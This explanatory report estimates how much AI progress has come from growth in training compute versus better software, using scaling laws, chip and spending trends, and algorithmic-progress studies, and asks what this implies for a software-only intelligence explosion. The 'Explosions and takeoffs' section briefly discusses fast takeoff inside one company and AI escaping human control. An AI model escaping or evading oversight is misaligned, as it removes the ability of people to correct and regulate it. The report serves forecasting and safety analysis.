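# Compute scaling versus software gains in AI progress, and what the split says about a software-only intelligence explosion

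## What does it mean to divide AI progress between compute and software?

AI models have improved for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power for each new model, and they keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. Researchers call these two sources of progress compute and software, and have tried to measure how much each has contributed. The split matters for forecasts because companies need about two years to build one of the largest data centres, while a better training method needs no construction. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they come to do nearly all of it, they could in principle keep improving software even without new chips. Researchers disagree about whether the result would be a runaway acceleration or a short burst.

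### How compute becomes capability

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network made of layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

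The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, describes how models are trained and used. In pre-training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the network learns from a huge and varied body of material, mostly by predicting the next word of a text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model for a user is called inference. Reasoning models use extra compute during inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used during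 inference.

More training compute yields more capability along a surprisingly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The first fraction is the error from having too small a model, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is the error from having seen too little text, which shrinks as D grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so more compute allows a larger model, more data or both. The exponents make the gains slow but steady. If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters would have half the error due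 to its size, and the next tenfold increase would halve that error again.

So what counts is the factor by which developers multiply compute. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a planning document from Google DeepMind, cite experiments in which this regularity held while compute, data and model size grew across six orders of magnitude. They also cite work that finds average benchmark scores fairly predictable from compute. But the law covers only prediction error, and it is harder to predict which skills will appear at a given error. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

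### Effective compute and the logarithmic share

Suppose a developer plots capability against training compute and then finds a better method. The new method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so the curve moves to the left. The compute-equivalent gain measures this move as how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. A method that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, has a gain of about 7 over earlier designs (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 46).

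Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. If a new model uses 4 times the compute of its predecessor and methods that are 3 times as efficient, it has 12 times the effective compute. With the old methods, matching the new model would have taken 12 times the predecessor's compute. The developer could also have used the new methods to match the predecessor's performance with a third of its compute.

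The concept has known weaknesses. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's inputs, the new curve need not be parallel to the old one. If it is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so no single number describes it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also moves the curve left, because the small model reaches a given capability with less compute. But it does not let anyone surpass the large model with the same amount of compute. The usual accounting also leaves out the compute that went into the large model, which makes the small one look more efficient than it is.

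If we divide the twelvefold gain by subtraction, the shares depend on which factor we count first. If we count compute first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4, and software then raises it from 4 to 12, so software gets 8 of the 11 units gained. If we count software first, it gets only 2 of the 11. Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The factor of 4 from compute is 2 doublings, the factor of 3 from software is about 1.58 doublings, and the combined factor of 12 is their sum, 3.58. Compute's share is then 2 out of 3.58, or 56 per cent, whichever factor comes first. Doublings are also the sensible unit because each doubling of compute gives a similar step on the scaling curve.

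Ho and colleagues apply this arithmetic to language models from 2014 to 2023. They estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold and that better pre-training methods gave a further gain of about 22,000-fold, for a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. A million is 6 factors of ten and 22,000 is about 4.3, so compute's share is 58 per cent, which they describe as "slightly under two-thirds". They call the picture stylised, which is fair because the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation and no single comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

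Software's share of AI progress is its share of the growth in effective compute, which does not directly measure how useful models have become. That share falls whenever compute grows faster, even if software keeps improving at the same rate. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation for the shrinking share of algorithms in the later years of their data.

### Money, chips and software

Training compute can grow because a developer spends more money or because hardware engineers build chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. If a company doubles its spending while chips do 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar, it gets 3 times the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard breaks the growth down physically, into more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips, and estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Separating spending from chip performance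 is useful because investors and revenue limit spending, while engineering and factories limit chip performance.

Software progress covers every gain that does not come from more compute. It includes better network architectures and training algorithms, cleaner or better-chosen data, better post-training, and better scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks). Older papers often call all of this algorithmic progress. In this report, that phrase means only better architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) and training methods, because the evidence on data is rather different. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so their 22,000-fold gain excludes gains from post-training. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

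Some software gains reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, and others produce an ability that no earlier model had. Eth and Davidson's examples are the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly reduced compute use, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which mostly added new capability. The two kinds of gain are hard to separate in practice, because a developer who saves compute in training can use it to train a larger model.

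### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use their chips for the final training run that produces a released model, the experiments that come before it, and inference. "Training compute" normally refers to the final run alone, which can mislead. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. But OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, since its research and development (R&D) budget for compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

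Final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and their figures come to about 23 and 12 per cent. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Inference is a separate cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between R&D and inference.

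Developers run so many experiments because ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, as Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said. They learn which ideas still work only by trying them at scale. Experiment compute is therefore an input to software progress, even though the effective compute of the finished model doesn't include it.

Inference also matters because, once an AI system can do a researcher's job, every chip that runs it supplies research labour. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They add that early systems might need far more compute per task, so the first automated researchers could be slow or few.

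A company with a fixed stock of chips can thus still shift chips from customers to experiments, or let a training run go on for longer, but only up to a limit. If OpenAI had put its whole 2024 R&D budget into final training runs, it could have raised their compute about tenfold, but only once, and it would have had nothing left for testing ideas.

### Explosions and takeoffs

In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. At the time, a better machine would have meant better hardware as much as better programs. A software-only intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which AI systems that do AI research make progress faster and faster while the stock of hardware stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also holds the number of human researchers fixed, so the AI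 systems have to sustain the acceleration themselves. Each round of improvement must arrive sooner than the last, even though later discoveries take more work because the easy ones are made first. If the work required grows faster than the AI workforce, progress slows down again, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software. Real companies would keep buying chips, and Eth and Davidson note that extra hardware would make an explosion more likely. The question is now well within the mainstream of the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors.

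Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In a gradual takeoff this takes years or decades. AI systems help with research, but each large advance still requires new data centres, more power and the money to pay for them, and other companies and governments can watch the construction. In a fast takeoff it takes months. One company automates its own research, gives the automated researchers its existing chips, and trains several generations of models before anyone outside has used the first. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, the leading company uses about 35 per cent of its compute for its AI researchers' experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the researchers themselves.

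AI progress could be fast without a single sudden leap. Shah and colleagues plan on the assumption that capability rises without large jumps as long as compute and research effort rise smoothly, but they still think this progress could take very little calendar time. Progress could also be fast without a true explosion, since Eth and Davidson calculate that even a feedback loop that fizzles out could give a year of rapid progress just after AI takes over the research.

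The difference in speed matters greatly for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems fail first, in public, and outsiders have time to study the failures, write rules and build defences before stronger systems arrive. A fast takeoff could happen mostly inside one company, with models that no regulator or independent tester has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders already know little about the systems that companies use only internally. Eth and Davidson add that many proposed regulations would apply only to training runs above a certain size, and that rapid software progress would make any such threshold obsolete.

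Even if past gains came mostly from chips, that doesn't settle whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Taken at face value, the estimate for 2014 to 2023 implies that if training compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow at about 42 per cent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a gradual takeoff. But a large population of AI researchers would improve software faster than people did, while the lack of new chips would hold back experiments and larger training runs, and some past software gains may have depended on both.

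## How fast has training compute grown, and how much of that is better chips or more money?

Training compute for the largest AI models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year for more than a decade. Developers rarely publish the figure, so researchers estimate it from what companies disclose about their chips and the length of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that compute for "notable" models, which include highly cited, widely used and record-setting systems, grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Compute for frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest at their release, grew faster over the whole period, by a factor of 5.3 a year, but slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. One possible reason is that early researchers used far fewer chips than they could have bought, so they could scale up quickly until runs passed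 about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown depends on which models are counted. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute simulating games, lowers the recent rate to 3.3.

Training compute for language models started small and grew about 9.5-fold a year from 2017. Since language models caught up with the frontier in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, it has grown about 5-fold a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. From there, the largest model would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 if compute grew 4-fold a year, or 3 × 10^25 if it grew 5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

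In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute had grown 5 times a year since 2020, but the recent part of that trend is based on less data. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's compute in a little over five years, or growth of 4.3 times a year. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Outsiders have no firm figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

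The companies' total computing capacity is an indirect check. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip), so capacity grew about 4 times a year. Newer figures on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page show Anthropic's spending on compute growing 4 times a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growing 3 times a year. These totals include experiments and inference, so the largest training run may have grown at a different rate.

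### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the theoretical speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI estimated how quickly these factors grew for 63 frontier models released since 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The achieved fraction of theoretical speed seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left this factor out because it had data on only 22 models.

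Faster chips contributed 0.50 doublings of training compute per year, more chips 0.76 and longer runs 0.61, for a total of 1.87. So faster chips account for 27 per cent of the growth, more chips for 41 per cent and longer runs for about a third. Multiplied together, the three factors give 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models are missing different data.

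*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and finds that the performance of the ten leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of that growth came from more chips and half from faster ones, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. The performance of company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year, if we count each machine's speed in the number format it handles fastest. Chips do more operations per second on shorter, less exact numbers, and developers have moved training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. Multiplying 3.0 by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in the length of training runs gives 4.2, which matches the growth in training compute. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so this match is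 encouraging but not conclusive.

Neither breakdown measures how much of the growth came from more performance per dollar, because faster chips also cost more. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and the number of chips by a factor of 1.6, so the cost per chip grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Part of the gain in speed therefore came from buying more expensive chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar is about 37 times higher.

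### Splitting the growth between money and hardware

To separate money from hardware, we can write compute as spending times performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the measured 5. In logarithms:

- Spending: log2(3.5) = 1.81 doublings a year
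- Performance per dollar: log2(1.49) = 0.58 doublings a year
- Total: 2.38 doublings a year

Spending thus accounts for 76 per cent of the growth in training compute and better hardware for 24 per cent. A longer training run counts as spending here because it occupies chips that could be used for something else.

The hardware figure is the less certain of the two. Its confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66, which would put hardware's share anywhere from 20 to 29 per cent. Epoch AI also found that performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses purchase prices and peak speeds from specification sheets, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because compute was scarce, so a dollar of rent recently bought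 less compute than the trend suggests.

Older estimates give similar shares. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. That cost includes staff, but only the part of the hardware's value that each run used up. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, combined annual spending growth of 2.6 times with an annual 1.35-fold gain in performance per dollar.

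| Estimate | Spending, growth per year | Performance per dollar, growth per year | Hardware's share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, training runs | 3.5× | 1.49× | 24% |
| Redwood Research, training runs | 2.6× | 1.35× | 24% |
| Cottier and colleagues, training runs | 2.4× | 1.35× (Epoch AI's estimate) | 26% |
| Pilz and colleagues, machines only | 1.9× | 1.32× (performance growth divided by cost growth) | 30% |

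The rows are not fully independent, since all of them rely partly on Epoch AI's data. Their estimates of total growth range from 2.5 to 5.2 times a year, partly because the last row leaves out run length. Hardware improvement accounts for no more than about a quarter of the growth in any row. If a company kept its training budget flat, its compute would grow only about 1.3 to 1.5 times a year.

### What a fixed stock of hardware would remove

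In a scenario with fixed hardware, a developer cannot install faster chips, even if Nvidia keeps designing them, or add more of the old ones, so extra money buys no extra computation. The developer can increase training compute only by running training for longer.

That slack is small because a long run locks in the methods available at its start. If a developer trains for t years to have the best possible model on a given date, the amount of computing is proportional to t, but the methods and chips are only e^(−gt) times as good as the latest ones, where g is their combined rate of improvement. The product t × e^(−gt) is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that software improves by a factor of 3 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and the best run lasts about 0.71 years. This matches the 8.6 months Epoch AI reports, with a confidence interval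 of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

With fixed hardware, the factor of 1.35 drops out and the limit on run length rises to about 11 months. But if AI researchers sped up software progress to 10x a year, the limit would fall to about 5 months. Faster software progress makes long runs less worthwhile, so run length would probably shrink in a software-only intelligence explosion.

A company could still buy or rent chips that others already own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rich enough company could therefore increase its compute several-fold even if no new chips were made. Models that hold one company's stock fixed leave out both these transfers and the chips already on order. The world's stock of AI compute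 roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows about 1.7-fold in six months. Fixed hardware is therefore a reasonable simplification for an explosion that takes a few months, but a poor one if it takes years.

### Limits on chips, power and money

An AI chip needs a logic die (the processor), stacks of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* data explorer lists these as the three main production bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023, with packaging the tightest in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on components between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

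Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. They can therefore still outbid makers of other electronics for logic dies, enough to double their share about three more times. They already use most of the packaging and memory, so making more AI chips requires more factories for both. Chip speed is harder to increase by spending more, because it improves in steps as new generations arrive.

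Power limits how many chips a company can run in one place. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, because performance grew much faster than energy efficiency, which improved 1.34-fold a year. On that trend the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. The price of electricity is a minor obstacle, since Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2 to 6 per cent of training costs. The hard part is getting permits, equipment and grid capacity in time. Companies can reduce the power needed at each site by splitting a training run across several, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

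The largest AI computing sites have so far grown faster than projected. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to a leading system of about 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts in June 2026. By November the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although the two sources convert chips slightly differently. The largest sites were also approaching a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Because sites take two years to build, the capacity available in 2028 depends mostly on commitments that companies have already made, and a cut in investment would take time to affect training runs.

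Capital looks like the hardest limit to escape. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending already absorbs most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry because together they used only 15 to 20 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's, and quadrupling it each year would require total investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

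### When growth may slow

The earliest forecast is that the largest training runs will stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to reach the economic limit on their length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown 2.4 to 2.7 times a year since 2018 instead of 4.2, so developers would have to add chips much faster to stay on trend. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that growth would already be slower, at about 3.5 times a year, because runs would stop getting longer. It expected growth to slow further by around 2029, when investment or chip factories reached their limits, and AI progress to slow perhaps two to three years later.

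More optimistic forecasts concern what is physically possible. According to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, while the existing trend requires only 10,000 times. Pilz and colleagues likewise think that chip output and hardware budgets could keep up until 2030, but they expect trouble with power. Epoch AI's trends dashboard says growth is set to continue through 2030, while its May 2026 newsletter calls the scaling of compute unsustainable unless the world economy changes soon. Both could be right if factories could make the chips but nobody could afford to buy them all. Since spending has driven about three-quarters of past growth, the newsletter's warning deserves more weight.

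Growth in chip sales may already be slowing. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Hints of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Even if investment stopped growing, companies would still add chips to their stock each year, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

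## How fast has software improved, and what does that leave as compute's share?

Chip makers publish the speed of their processors, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI software, so researchers infer its improvement from released models. They collect each model's capability, training compute and release date, and attribute to software whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. By most such estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year. Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year, so software and compute have probably contributed similar amounts, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which contributed more.

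### Following a fixed capability over time

The simpler method is to pick a level of performance, such as GPT-2's error on a standard text, list the later models that reach it, and keep those that used less training compute than any before them. On a chart of log compute against date, these models form a falling line whose slope is the rate of software progress. If the compute needed falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in two years, software has improved 10-fold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

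Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published an influential early estimate of software progress in 2020. Ho and colleagues recount that the pair re-implemented popular open-source models to see how much compute each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown knew the compute because they ran the models themselves, while later researchers have mostly had to rely on outside estimates.

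Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on language models, as a check on their main method. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. For Gopher, a larger model from 2021, it halved every 6.9 months, and for Megatron-LM every 14.9 months. These are yearly gains of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7 times, so the estimate depends heavily on the reference model, possibly because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Few later models have both a comparable score and a known compute figure, so each trend is fitted to a handful of points and can shift a lot when one of them changes.

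### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other method uses all the models at once. Ho and colleagues gathered about 400 language models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. About 230 had all the details they needed. They started from the scaling law given earlier, in which error falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow. They dropped the irreducible error E, which their data could not pin down, and let both remaining terms shrink with the publication year Y:

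L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model or more text lowers the error. The rates a and b describe how much the error falls each year for models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, which Ho and colleagues count as software progress. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest.

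For data, β is 0.040 and b is 0.036, so a year of software progress lowers the error as much as multiplying the data by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. For parameters, the factor is e^(0.004/0.068), or about 1.06. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a year of progress is worth about 2.6 times the compute. Ho and colleagues found a similar median across many resampled fits, with the compute needed halving every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which later work usually reports as "3 times".

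Each step divides one small, noisy number by another. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own, and when one is higher in a resampled fit, the other tends to be lower. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. A later interval, from updated data, was 1.5 to 64 times a year.

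Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement between particular pairs of models came from software. The result here too depends on the order in which the factors are counted, so they used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Between a recurrent network from 2012 (a type that processes text one word at a time) and an improved one from 2016, software accounts for 41 per cent of the fall in predicted error, and scaling up parameters and data accounts for 59 per cent. Software's share is 19 per cent between the 2012 network and GPT-3, and only 7 per cent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

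Compute scaling gets 60 to 95 per cent of the credit across all the pairs. The same paper's growth rates imply a lower share, 58 per cent, for 2014 to 2023. The shares differ partly because compute grew exceptionally fast between the later models, and partly because the Shapley values divide up a reduction in error rather than the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues say only that this analysis "weakly supports" the view that compute mattered more.

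Earlier work on image classification gave software a larger role. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributed roughly 45 per cent of the improvement to compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to more data. Hardware and software have also contributed about equally in some areas outside machine learning. In one test that Ho and colleagues describe, 2019 programs for solving logic problems running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware.

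### Estimates from recent models

Word-prediction error is a poor guide to how useful today's models are, and the best models reach the top score on most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability number C, that each benchmark has a difficulty, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. They estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores across 179 models. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

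They then assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from scaling up, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within families that one company had trained on the same recipe, so that differences in software could not distort the result. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of software progress therefore improved capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

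If compute grows 5-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units of capability a year. A 6-fold yearly software gain adds another 0.30, for a total of 0.57. This is close to the frontier's actual recent advance of 0.55 units a year. On these numbers, compute's share is just under half.

The value of k is the weak point of this estimate. The Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, so extra compute raised capability less than in the two older families. Llama 3.1 alone gives a software improvement rate of 20× a year, while the older families give 5× and 4×. Ho and colleagues found no good reason to exclude Llama 3.1, though they are more suspicious of it.

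Other ways of analysing the same collection of models gave quite different answers:

| Method | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families (main estimate) | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from all models together, ignoring date | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability (median) | 10× | 2× to 400× |

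The second row is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a fit that ignores the date attributes some of the software gains to compute. The third row is meant to separate the two, but they have risen so closely together that the data barely allow it.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reached the highest estimates, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He tracked the compute needed to reach fixed capability levels, using models released from March 2023 to September 2025, Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year for the median level, and 57-fold per year in an average weighted by his judgement of each level's reliability. His overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with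 an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Scher says he measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast later developers can match a result that someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is how much further the best model could go with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows the result is possible and can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing. Compute's share of AI progress and the question of an intelligence explosion both depend on frontier progress. Scher's rates are more useful for estimating how quickly a dangerous capability would spread to developers with less money.

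In 2026 Anson Ho, who co-wrote both of the statistical papers, surveyed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter. Another estimate in his survey, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, was that software improved 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2 to 40. Across all the studies, the error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, though he said it might change from one day to the next. His figure is higher than those in the papers he co-wrote partly because it is meant to include gains from post-training, which the studies mostly miss.

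### Compute's share at different rates

On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of progress is ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(s)), where c is the yearly growth in training compute and s is the yearly gain from software. The table shows the share for 5-fold growth in compute, and for 4-fold growth in case the recent pace has been slower.

| Software gain per year | Basis | Compute's share if compute grows 5× | If compute grows 4× |
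|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 70% | 67% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 59% | 56% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 47% | 44% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 41% | 38% |
| 50× | High end of Ho's 2026 range | 29% | 26% |

Uncertainty about compute growth changes compute's share by about three percentage points, while uncertainty about software progress changes it by more than 40. Compute and software contribute equally if software improves as fast as compute grows, by a factor of 5 a year. Most of the recent intervals include that rate, although the regression on compute and date together suggests a factor of at least 7. The common claim that most progress has come from compute therefore depends on the lower estimates of software progress, which mainly describe pre-training before 2024.

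Better hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If software improves threefold a year, better chips supply about 14 per cent of all progress and spending about 45 per cent. If it improves tenfold a year, the shares are 10 and 31 per cent. In that second case, if compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow at 59 per cent of its former logarithmic rate. The figures for 2014 to 2023 imply 42 per cent.

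### What could bias the estimates

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most serious statistical objection. Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation treats software quality as the same for every developer in a given year, but some developers have better methods than others and know this when they decide how much compute to use. Because the equation leaves out these differences, fitting it attributes their effect to whichever of its variables correlate with them.

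If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit credits their whole advantage to data, so it overestimates how much scaling helps and underestimates software progress. The opposite happens if developers with better methods use less data because they can lead the field without more. Models trained on less data then do surprisingly well, so scaling looks less useful than it is and the estimate of software progress comes out too high. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible. In his simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and as 93 per cent when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed that developers differ.

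Whitfill's evidence that the real bias is upwards comes from the exponent β. Experiments that vary only the amount of data, with the methods fixed, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is b divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes that rate about nine times too large. Correcting for this would reduce progress from 3 times a year to 1.13 times a year (3^(1/9)) and raise compute's share to 93 per cent.

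Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the gap has a competing explanation. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute in the 2024 dataset used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues show that in much of that range, the scaling law behind the 0.37 figure and an older law with much smaller exponents predict similar slopes, so the two could hardly be told apart using their data. Their own exponent for compute, about 0.05, is almost exactly that of the older law. On this evidence alone, a ninefold error is possible but not likely.

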